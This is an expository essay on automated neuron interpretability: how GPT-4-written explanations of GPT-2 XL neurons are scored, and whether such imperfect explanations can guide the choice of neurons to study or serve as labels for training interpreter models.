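# Using imperfect neuron explanations to find neurons worth studying and to train automated interpreters

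## How neurons are explained and how explanations are scored

Automated interpretability is the use of one language model to describe what goes on inside another. A language model computes a huge number of intermediate values to predict the next word of a text, and nobody designed those values to mean anything in particular. Researchers can investigate what a value tracks by collecting the texts on which it is high and looking for what those texts have in common. They traditionally did this by hand, but in May 2023 a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 do it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) provides a short English description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, along with a score for how well each description predicts the neuron's behaviour.

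Most of the descriptions scored badly. Even so, a few hundred thousand rough descriptions might help researchers find neurons that deserve a closer look, and might serve as training examples for models that learn to interpret neurons. Whether they are good enough for either use depends largely on what exactly they describe and what a bad score means.

### Neurons, latents and the texts that activate them

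A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP block, which works on each token's vector separately. The MLP block multiplies the vector $x$ by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function $f$ to every coordinate of the result, and multiplies by another matrix:

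$$h = f(xW_1)\,W_2$$

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one coordinate of the intermediate vector $f(xW_1)$. A neuron therefore has one value per token, called its activation. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers.

An invented neuron might have activations of 0, 8, 1, 0, 0, 0 on the sentence "Don't stop at the bus stop", with each word treated as one token. It is strongly active on the first "stop" and inactive on the second. This one sentence fits many interpretations. For example, the neuron might respond to commands, or to the second word of any sentence. So researchers run a large body of text through the model, rank the excerpts by their highest activation, and read the top-ranked ones. If many of these contain phrases like "won't stop talking" and "don't stop now", the natural guess is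 that the neuron responds to "the word 'stop' after a negation". In this literature, such a guess is called an explanation, meaning a short description of the inputs that activate the neuron. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces a real example, neuron 131 in layer 5 of GPT-2. GPT-4 explained this neuron as responding to citations, and the neuron does activate on a bracketed reference to chapter and verse.

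Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so their top-activating texts are a mix of unrelated groups. *NeuronScope* (2026) formalizes this by treating the set $\mathcal{D}$ of texts with high activation as a mixture of components $\mathcal{D}_1, \dots, \mathcal{D}_K$, one for each distinct concept, and each component needs its own explanation. A single phrase for the whole neuron can either describe one component and leave out the rest, or be so general that it covers them all but predicts little. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it encodes concepts as combinations of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many of them.

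If concepts lie along combinations of neurons, it makes sense to look for the combinations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that does this. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ from the model under study into a much longer list of numbers $z_k$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the few that are not:

$$x \approx b + \sum_k z_k\, d_k$$

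Training pushes the rebuilt vector towards the original. Each $d_k$ is a direction in activation space. A direction and its value together form an SAE latent, which ideally stands for one concept. One family of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 9B has 131,000 latents per layer, and explaining every latent in the published autoencoders for the smaller Gemma 2 models would take tens of millions of explanations, according to Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They also found latents much more interpretable than neurons, even after zeroing all but the most active neurons to make the comparison fairer. Enthusiasm for SAEs has since cooled somewhat. Feldhus and Kopf point to negative results from 2025 in which SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations.

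The same procedure can be used to explain neurons and latents, since each produces one number per token. But a method that explains latents well may still fail on neurons, where one phrase often has to describe several unrelated patterns that activate the neuron.

### Explain, simulate, score

The 2023 procedure involves three models. The subject model, here GPT-2 XL, is the one under study. The explainer writes the explanation, and the simulator tests it. GPT-4 filled both roles.

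To explain a neuron, the team first ran the subject model over excerpts from its training data. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, of which the explainer saw the five with the highest activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in a set of course notes titled *Automated Interpretability*, give 50,000 excerpts and the top twenty. The figures of five and twenty may both be right, if the five shown were drawn from a pool of twenty. The explainer received each excerpt as a column of tokens, with the activation next to each one, and completed a sentence about what the neuron responds to.

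This format takes about four times as many tokens as the bare text and makes the text hard to read. Lee and colleagues tried showing the excerpt as ordinary prose followed by a list of the most active tokens. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. It also raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 with the weaker GPT-3.5 as explainer, but made no significant difference with GPT-4. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units and their explanations, still offered a modified version of the original format in 2025.

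The choice of excerpts affects the explanation at least as much as their layout does. Top-activating texts give specific explanations that may hold only for the strongest activations. In July 2024, EleutherAI, an open-source research group, tested this on SAE latents and found that explanations written from a sample across the whole range of activations worked better on weakly activating texts. Paulo and colleagues, from the same group, add that sampling this widely can also produce explanations too broad to mean much.

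Simulation comes next. The simulator receives the explanation and some excerpts that the explainer has not seen, without any activations, and predicts on a scale from 0 to 10 how active the neuron is on each token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $s_i$ and the real ones $a_i$, over all the tokens $i$ in the test excerpts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

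Here $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means that there is no linear relation at all. The invented neuron from above shows how this works out for three candidate explanations:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | Predicted from "'stop' after a negation" | Predicted from "vehicles" |
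|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 8 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| at | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| stop | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.60** | **0.99** | **−0.23** |

For "the word 'stop'", the real activations average 1.5 and the predictions average 3. The products of the deviations from these averages sum to 45, and the squared deviations sum to 51.5 for the real activations and 108 for the predictions. The correlation is therefore $45/\sqrt{51.5 \times 108}$, or about 0.60. Halving every prediction would leave it unchanged, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The simulator only has to predict where the neuron activates and how strong the activations are relative to one another.

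If the sentence ends at "bus", without its last word, the broad explanation and the precise one lead to identical predictions and earn identical scores. The choice of test excerpts therefore matters. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version of the score, which uses ten excerpts, five top-activating and five random. Top-activating excerpts are included because neurons are inactive most of the time, so a handful of random excerpts would often contain almost nothing to predict. But in top-activating excerpts nearly every "stop" is of the right kind, and five random excerpts are unlikely to include a bus stop. As a result, the simulation score mostly rewards an explanation for covering the neuron's strongest activations and does little to penalize it for being too broad.

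### Detection, fuzzing and generation

Simulation is also expensive, because the simulator must produce a number for every token. EleutherAI found that simulating a latent on five examples took a prompt of about 24,000 tokens, while detection and fuzzing, the cheaper tests it proposed as replacements, each took fewer than 800. At July 2024 prices, scoring a million latents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by either detection or fuzzing.

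Both treat an explanation as a rule for sorting texts, which can fail on recall or precision. Recall is the share of activating texts that fit the explanation. Precision is the share of texts fitting the explanation that activate the unit. For a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall, because it misses every "won't".

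For detection, a judge model reads the explanation and a handful of whole texts, then picks out the texts that should activate the unit. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent for the tight end, a position in American football. The judge should select a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about month names in *The Lord of the Rings*. EleutherAI's version uses fifty activating texts per latent, five from each tenth of the activation range, plus twenty random texts that do not activate it. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on the two groups. Weak activations therefore count as much as strong ones, unlike in simulation on top-activating excerpts. Detection does not test whether the explanation identifies where in the text the unit is active. An explanation that gets only the topic right ("American football") can score well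 if the non-activating texts are about other things, as random texts usually are.

Fuzzing closes part of that gap. The judge sees activating texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the right tokens are marked. For example, marking "tight end" in a sentence is correct, but marking "about" in a sentence from a page about line coaches is not. Since every text is on topic, knowing the topic alone doesn't help the judge, so fuzzing rewards explanations that identify the particular words. On SAE latents of GPT-2, the average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated at 0.61 with the simulation score. This suggests that they measure related things, though ranking units by one would still give a good deal different order from ranking them by the other.

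For the generation score, a model writes new texts to fit the explanation, and the score is the share of them that activate the unit. Given "the word 'stop'", the model would write about bus stops and full stops, which would not activate the latent, so the explanation would score lower for being too broad. If the explanation were "'stop' after 'don't'", all ten sentences would activate the latent, and the score would not show that the explanation omits "won't". Generation therefore favours precision, which makes it a useful complement to simulation, which tends to favour recall. When EleutherAI had a model write ten texts for each of 300 explanations of GPT-2 latents, a significant fraction of the explanations did not produce texts that activated the latent, though weak writing by the model may account for some of that. An earlier method called SASC, which Atkinson and Feucht also describe,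 uses a graded version of this score. It subtracts the unit's average response to unrelated text from its average response to text written for the explanation, and expresses the difference in standard deviations.

Paulo and colleagues define three further scores. Surprisal scoring checks whether the explanation helps a language model predict the activating texts better than a stock explanation does, and whether the gain is smaller on other texts. Embedding scoring turns the explanation and the texts into vectors and checks whether the activating texts lie closer to the explanation than other texts do. Both again test how well the explanation sorts activating texts from others. Intervention scoring instead changes the unit's value while the subject model generates text, then measures how much more plausible a judge model rates the explanation given the resulting text.

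The last of these exists because some units can be understood only through their effects. EleutherAI found a latent in Pythia, a small open model, that was active on various function words and punctuation marks in which the explainer could find no pattern. The latent made the tokens "her", "she" and "herself" more likely to come next.

OpenAI's summary of the 2023 work describes the same difficulty for neurons. A neuron that is active on full stops might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and a description of the neuron's inputs would be the same in either case.

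### What the 2023 run found

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues counted 1,700, or 0.6 per cent, which is well above 1,000 but still a small share.

Lee and colleagues reran the original prompt on neurons drawn evenly from all 48 layers. GPT-4 again wrote the explanations, but they had to use a weaker simulator because the public interface to GPT-4 did not expose the token probabilities that simulation needs. The average score was 0.12. They also reran neurons that had all scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's run, and these averaged 0.23. The weaker simulator probably explains part of the drop. Some drop would also be expected because the neurons were selected on a noisy score, and those that scored above 0.35 by luck would tend to score lower when rerun.

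People can rate an explanation highly even when its correlation score is low. Five of the paper's authors compared GPT-4's explanations of neurons from this better-scoring group with displays of the real activations, without knowing which prompt had produced which explanation. They gave the explanations from the original prompt an average of 4.4 out of 5. An explanation can evidently match what a reader notices in the highlighted texts and still fail to predict most of the variation from token to token.

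Scores were lower in later layers, and the thousand best-explained neurons were mostly in early layers. Scores also fell steeply as the subject model grew. OpenAI thought this might be because larger models have more late layers, which are harder to explain. Scores rose slowly as the explainer became more capable, although even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Revising explanations also raised scores. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own explanation, the team looked up how the neuron responded to them, and GPT-4 used the results to rewrite the explanation. Training subject models with different activation functions raised scores too.

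One experiment suggests that the neurons themselves were a large part of the reason explanations scored poorly. The team started from a random direction in the activation space of layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the simulator's predictions, and repeated the cycle. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the neurons of that layer. Some of the gain is expected because the procedure optimises the score it reports, but the same explainer did far better when it was not limited to individual neurons.

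### Two uses for imperfect explanations

One reader of the 2023 release suggested a crowd-sourced game in which people would guess at explanations of neurons and GPT-4 would only check the guesses. The reader doubted that this could cover a model the size of GPT-3, but thought it might still help to find interesting neurons or to train an AI to interpret them.

Researchers looking for interesting neurons have to choose a few to examine closely from a very large number. OpenAI hoped that better explanations would let researchers quickly uncover interesting facts about a model's computations. EleutherAI suggested using methods that need little compute to map out the relevant latents, and more compute-intensive methods to determine what they do. A high explanation score is a poor guide on its own. OpenAI reported that most neurons scoring 0.8 or more were not very interesting, while many interesting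 ones had explanations that missed what they were doing. Sorting by score would put mostly uninteresting neurons first, so researchers also need to consider what the explanations say when choosing which neurons to study.

Training an interpreter uses both explanations and their scores. Paulo and colleagues want efficient scoring partly so that scores can serve as feedback for training explainer models. The 2023 release already contained the data needed for this. According to the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms mirrors, the release includes each neuron's top-activating texts, samples from several bands of activation and a random sample, along with the scored explanations and the simulator's predictions. The README also records a bug that the team found in August 2023. They had run GPT-2 with a slightly different version of its activation function, so the stored activations are slightly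 wrong. For GPT-2 small, whose explanations OpenAI released later, the median error was 0.009.

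## Why a flawed explanation could still help, and when it could not

Both uses can tolerate some errors in the explanations. Researchers who pick neurons by reading explanations go on to examine those neurons directly, so picking one because of a wrong explanation wastes little more than some time. A model trained on many explanations learns what they have in common, so mistakes that differ from one explanation to the next tend to cancel out. But researchers don't examine the neurons they passed over, so they can miss one worth studying because its explanation was wrong, and training doesn't cancel a mistake that most of the explanations share. Whether the explanations are useful therefore depends more on which errors they contain than on their average accuracy.

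### What makes a neuron interesting

Researchers may call a neuron interesting because it matches a query, causes a behaviour of concern, changed during fine-tuning, or does more than detect a single token. A neuron can have one of these properties without the others, so each needs its own test.

A neuron matches a query if it is active on texts that fit the query and inactive on the rest. Explanations are most directly relevant to this property, because *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines their goal as describing which inputs activate a unit. Testing a match requires fresh texts, some of which should be near misses, such as an English text about the Portuguese language for the query "Portuguese".

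A neuron causes a behaviour if changing its activation changes the behaviour, so testing for this requires an intervention. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) measured both properties on SAE latents of Gemma 2 9B. For each of 20 concepts, an AI agent wrote its own test texts, looked up which of a layer's latents were active on them, and submitted one latent. The researchers measured how well that latent separated texts about the concept from near misses and unrelated texts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 92.91, close to the 98.92 for latents chosen by experts.

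For the causal test, the researchers added the latent's direction to the model's activations while it generated text. A judge model rated how strongly the text expressed the concept, compared with the better of two controls (no intervention, or a random direction). Kimi K3 scored 30.26 and the experts' latents scored 57.75. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because some of the experts' latents came from public steering presets, and the researchers set the intervention strength differently for those. Even so, the experts' latents alone show that latents can separate the texts almost perfectly but steer the model only moderately well.

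A safety researcher may instead want the neurons that changed when a developer fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a measure that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. It takes the same harmful requests $x$, runs them through the model before and after fine-tuning, and averages the absolute difference in the neuron's activation $a_n$:

$$S(n) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\bigl|a_n^{\text{tuned}}(x) - a_n^{\text{base}}(x)\bigr|$$

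An explanation written for one version of the model contains no information about the other version. Writing an explanation for each version might not help much either, because the two explanations can differ in wording when the neuron hasn't changed, or agree because the explainer missed the change both times.

Many neurons respond to one token wherever it occurs. To find neurons that do more than this, researchers can compare the explanation with a baseline that predicts each activation from the current token alone. For the invented neuron that is active on "stop" after a negation, the baseline would predict 4 for both occurrences of "stop", the average of 8 and 0. Its predictions would have a correlation of 0.62 with the real activations, compared with 0.99 for the precise explanation, which is evidence that context matters. A member of the OpenAI team found neurons for similes by comparison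 with token baselines, according to the list of contributions in the paper by Bills and colleagues. The project's README on Ecosyste.ms also links to a list of neurons that activation-based explanations explain well but tokens do not.

### Choosing neurons by what their explanations describe

Once every neuron has an explanation, a language model can compare all of them with a query and flag the ones that fit. Suppose the subject model has 458,752 neurons, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does, and 500 of them are relevant to the query. Suppose also that this procedure flags 60% of the relevant neurons and, by mistake, 1% of the others. (Everything here except the number of neurons is invented for the sake of the arithmetic.)

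The flagged list then contains 300 relevant neurons and about 4,580 irrelevant ones, so only 6.1% of it is relevant. But a neuron picked at random has a 0.11% chance of being relevant, so the list has an enrichment of about 56. To find ten relevant neurons, a researcher would have to examine about 163 from the list or about 9,200 at random. At ten minutes per neuron, using the list would take 27 hours instead of roughly 1,500.

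In general, if a share $\pi$ of all neurons is relevant, and the procedure flags a share $r$ of the relevant neurons (the recall) and a share $f$ of the others (the false-alarm rate), then

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The denominator is the share of all neurons that are on the list. When relevant neurons are rare and false alarms outnumber them, the enrichment is close to $r/f$, which is 60 in this example.

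| Recall | False-alarm rate | Neurons flagged | Relevant share of list | Enrichment | Relevant neurons missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 4,883 | 6.1% | 56 | 200 |
| 30% | 1% | 4,733 | 3.2% | 29 | 350 |
| 90% | 1% | 5,033 | 8.9% | 82 | 50 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 758 | 39.6% | 363 | 200 |
| 60% | 5% | 23,213 | 1.3% | 12 | 200 |

Halving recall only halves the enrichment, so a drop in recall matters little unless it is very large. The false-alarm rate can vary far more. Vague explanations raise it. For example, "words related to medicine" fits a query about drug doses, but also fits queries about surgery, hospitals and nursing. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the list is still twelve times better than chance, but it has more than 23,000 entries, too many to examine by hand.

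Someone who wants a few good examples to study can ignore the neurons that a search misses, but someone who wants to show that a model contains no neuron of a certain kind cannot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model contains exactly one such neuron, and that the researcher checks every flagged neuron correctly and finds nothing. With a recall of 60%, the chance that the neuron exists falls only to $0.1 \times 0.4 / (0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9)$, or about 4.3%. If three neurons drive the behaviour and each has an independent 60% chance of being flagged, the search finds at least one of them 94% of the time but all three only 22% of the time. Finding one might be enough if it leads the researcher to the rest, but not if disabling the behaviour requires disabling all three.

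Assuming independence is also optimistic. If a neuron's top-activating texts are all about cooking, the explanation will be about cooking and will omit a weaker response to questions about poisons. Bills and colleagues warn that even high-scoring explanations only describe a correlation and could do very poorly on texts unlike the ones they came from. Safety searches tend to be about rare and unusual inputs, so they may well have lower recall than a search for, say, neurons about football.

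### Choosing neurons by their scores

A researcher could also ignore the content of the explanations and start with the neurons whose explanations score highest. This works only if interesting neurons are easier to explain than other neurons, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 XL suggests they are harder. Bills and colleagues suggest that a neuron may be hard to explain because its behaviour is too complex for a short description, or because it represents a concept people have no word for. Such a neuron would get a bad explanation, but a researcher might find it more interesting than one that responds to the token "the".

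If 5% of all neurons pass a score threshold but only 2% of the interesting ones do, the enrichment is 0.4, and picking at random would be better. A score threshold can do the same harm when a researcher uses it to narrow the results of a search by content. Suppose it keeps 20% of the 300 relevant neurons from above and 40% of the 4,580 irrelevant ones. The list shrinks to about 1,890 neurons, of which 60 are relevant. The relevant share drops from 6.1% to 3.2%, and the search loses another 240 relevant neurons.

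Evidence from SAEs suggests that scores are a weak guide to causal importance. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and gave each an interpretability score (a form of detection score) and a steering score. The two rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified, steering worked much better and the correlation with interpretability vanished. The study compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't directly show how well scores would rank the latents within one SAE, and it didn't test neurons. Still, it gives little reason to expect the highest-scoring units to have the largest effects.

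A low score, however, is a reason to distrust the explanation, and so a reason not to rule out a neuron just because its explanation looks irrelevant.

### Errors that average out and errors that a student inherits

For training, the explanations serve as labels: the student model sees information about a neuron and learns to produce its explanation. Suppose the error in each label has a part $b$ that is the same for all similar neurons and a random part with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the student in effect averages over $n$ similar neurons, its expected squared error is

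$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, a hundred similar examples reduce the random part from 1 to 0.1, but the shared part stays at 0.3 however many examples there are.

Nobody can average explanations, because they are sentences, but something similar holds for labels that are categories. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The best network still reached over 90% accuracy. Out of 101 labels for a picture of a seven, about 11 are "seven" and about 10 are each of the other digits, so a network that learns these proportions still ranks "seven" first. Biased noise also did little harm, as long as the correct label stayed the most common by at least a small margin. More noise increased the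 number of correct labels the network needed to reach 90% accuracy, from 2,000 with 10 random labels for each correct one to 10,000 with 50.

An explainer that is right only 40% of the time might still be a good teacher if its mistakes are scattered over many different wrong descriptions. If it instead gives the same overly broad description 50% of the time, the student will learn that description, even though just as many labels are correct. Errors can also be concentrated in certain neurons, which an average doesn't show. An explainer that does well on early layers but makes the same mistake throughout the late ones could have a decent average and still teach the student nothing true about late layers. Work on label noise distinguishes errors that are independent of the particular example from errors that depend on it. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural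 Networks* (2020), most methods then available dealt with the independent kind. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) lists several models of the dependent kind, such as Massart noise, in which every example can have its own error rate. For labels with two classes, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1 at every input, because agreement with the truth on average isn't enough.

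The clearest demonstration comes from OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The weak teacher could use only some of the features in that representation, while the student could use all of them and so could copy the teacher exactly. The student hardly improved on the teacher. When the team instead trained the student on true labels, randomly flipped until they were only as accurate as the teacher's, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of a weak teacher's labels. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the teacher had before the flips, because it removed the random errors but kept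 the teacher's own.

Large pretrained students do better than this might suggest. On a set of language tasks, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that weak teacher and a GPT-4 trained on true labels. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones. When the student was much more capable than the teacher, though, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the teacher's errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* later showed how a student can correct its teacher's errors and also extend to cases where the teacher's confidence is low. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier theoretical accounts of such gains assumed the student had more capacity, stronger regularization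 or early stopping.

One reason this may not carry over to neurons is that GPT-4 had probably learned most of what it needed for those language tasks before it saw any weak labels, so the labels only had to bring out an existing ability. Finding what a set of highlighted texts has in common is arguably a familiar task too. But reading a neuron's meaning from a raw vector of numbers is unfamiliar, so a student may have little besides its labels to learn from.

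Shared errors are also hard to detect from the labels alone. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn by linear regression from several weak teachers. In the simplest case, the student's squared error is a fixed minimum plus the part of the teachers' combined error that the student can represent. They construct two cases in which the teachers' average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Comparing the teachers with one another cannot reveal an error they all make, because shifting the truth by some amount and every teacher's error by the opposite amount would leave all the labels unchanged. Telling these situations apart requires some clean labels.

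Five explainers may therefore agree on a neuron explanation that is too broad. Bills and colleagues encountered overly broad explanations, and their list of contributions credits a team member with noticing the problem first. Using different models as explainers may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

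### How much best-of-k selection improves the labels

A natural way to get better explanations is to write $k$ of them for each neuron and keep the one with the highest score. The score will go up, but the quality of the explanations will generally go up by less, and we can calculate the difference under simple assumptions.

Let $q$ be an explanation's true quality, meaning the score it would get from a flawless judge on unlimited text. The measured score is $s = q + e$, where the error $e$ comes from the choice of test excerpts and the faults of the simulator. Suppose that across the candidates for one neuron, $q$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_q^2$, and $e$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_e^2$ and independent of $q$. The scores are then normal with variance $\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2$. If $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent standard normal variables,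 the best score exceeds the average by

$$\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{best}}] - \mu = m_k\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

The next step is a standard result, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use in their study of imperfect reward models. Given a score $s$, the expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(s-\mu)$$

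Only this fraction of the increase in score is real. Putting in the expected best score gives the gain in quality:

$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{best}}] - \mu = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}\; m_k$$

For $k = 25$, $m_k$ is about 1.97. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the score rises by about 0.28 and the quality by about 0.14.

| Candidates $k$ | Spread of quality $\sigma_q$ | Spread of error $\sigma_e$ | Rise in score | Rise in quality |
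|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.008 |

A noisier score makes selection look more successful but work less well. The last row is the case to worry about. If the explainer never writes a good explanation for a certain neuron, selection cannot find one. All 25 candidates will be about equally bad, and selection will mostly pick whichever one got a lucky score.

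*Embedded Agency* (2019) states the general principle that even if every estimate is unbiased, the one selected for being the best is biased. Scoring the winners again on new excerpts easily removes the bias that comes from chance in which excerpts were used, but not the bias from errors the simulator repeats across excerpts. If half of the error variance in the first row comes from these repeated errors, the new scores would show a gain of 0.21, when the real gain is still 0.14.

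The derivation also makes selection look safer than it is, because under its assumptions a higher score always means a higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues treated one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller models to imitate it, and selected answers by the smaller models' scores. As they selected harder, the true score first rose and then fell, which cannot happen if the errors are normal and independent. Independence could easily fail for neuron explanations. A weak simulator may apply "'stop' after a negation" less accurately than "the word 'stop'", which would give the better explanation the more negative error. If $c$ is the covariance between quality and error, the numerator of the fraction above becomes $\sigma_q^2 + c$. When $c < -\sigma_q^2$, selecting for higher scores lowers expected quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that for normal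 variables this cannot happen as long as the true goal varies more than the error. Researchers would have to measure whether quality varies more than the error for a given explainer and simulator.

### What each use has to demonstrate

For triage, enrichment over random picking is too low a bar, because other methods can choose neurons with little compute and no explanations. *Tripwire* (2026) screens every neuron in a model for relevance to safety. It keeps the neurons that are more active on harmful texts than on safe ones, tests whether the difference is statistically significant, drops neurons that are also strongly active on ordinary tasks, and ranks the rest by the size of the difference. A keyword search through each neuron's top-activating texts takes even less compute. If either method produced a list of the same length in which 10% of the neurons were relevant, that list would be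 a better choice than the one with an enrichment of 56.

A fair comparison gives each method the same effort, counting both computation and the researcher's time. The test of relevance should fit the meaning of "interesting" being used, and whoever judges relevance shouldn't see the explanations. Explanations take a lot of effort to produce, but only once, and they can then be used for any number of queries, whereas an activation contrast needs new example texts for each query. Explanations can also turn up things nobody had thought to look for, which a contrast can't do.

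Recall is harder to measure than enrichment. In the example above, 200 of the roughly 454,000 unflagged neurons are relevant, so a researcher sampling at random would have to check about 2,270 on average to find one. A more practical method is to start from neurons whose role is already known from interventions and count how many of them the explanations would have flagged.

For training, the student has to do better on neurons that were in neither the training data nor the selection, and the measure of success has to differ from the score used to select the labels. If that was a simulation score, a generation score would at least reveal explanations that are too broad. A judge model from another developer is preferable to one from the same family, though the evidence on correlated errors makes this only a partial remedy. Human-checked explanations, or units whose function researchers built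 in, could provide the clean labels that Li and Cai's argument requires. Researchers should also compare the student with the explainer that produced its labels and with an identical student trained on the same number of unselected explanations. Without the second comparison, they could not tell whether the selection helped or whether any large set of explanations would have done as well.

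## Tests of how accurate neuron explanations are

Explanations are accurate enough for choosing neurons if they put most of the relevant neurons on the right lists. Published tests usually measure how well one explanation predicts one unit's activations and rarely check such lists, so their results only indirectly show how well explanations rank neurons.

### How often the best-scoring explanations are right

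Huang and colleagues tested the explanations that had scored best in OpenAI's own evaluation. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8. Their "observational mode" treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string in a particular set and on no others. For the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains "2001" and, strictly speaking, "the year before 2002". Because such sets are infinite, the team tested samples from them.

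An explanation can be wrong because the neuron stays inactive on some strings that fit it or activates on some that don't. To look for the first kind of string, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each. To look for the second, they searched a large corpus for token sequences that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each one fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the rest.

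The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. So a typical neuron in this top group was inactive on about a third of the strings its explanation covers, and the explanation missed half of the strings that did activate the neuron. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the team paired the explanations with random neurons.

The paper concludes that it would be risky to rely on these explanations for downstream tasks. That seems right for tasks such as editing the model, but the comparison with random pairing matters more for choosing neurons. Someone looking for neurons that are active on colour words would do much better with these explanations than without them. The test is also strict, because it counts a neuron as active even if its activation on "bakery" is barely above zero. Recall would probably be higher for strong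 activations, but the study doesn't report recall for those separately.

Some errors hurt a search more than others. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it failed to activate on were ones that didn't follow "on". A search for neurons about the calendar would find this neuron, but a search for neurons about prepositional phrases would miss it. The team inspected 100 explanations with errors of omission, and in at least six the neuron was active on the opposite of what the explanation describes. For example, a neuron with the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" was about as active on "major" and "enormous" as on "minor" and "tiny". It would still be a useful result for a query about the size of changes, but a wrong one for a query about understatement. Most of the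 omissions were coherent groups of texts with no apparent connection to the explanation, and a query about one of those groups would miss the neuron.

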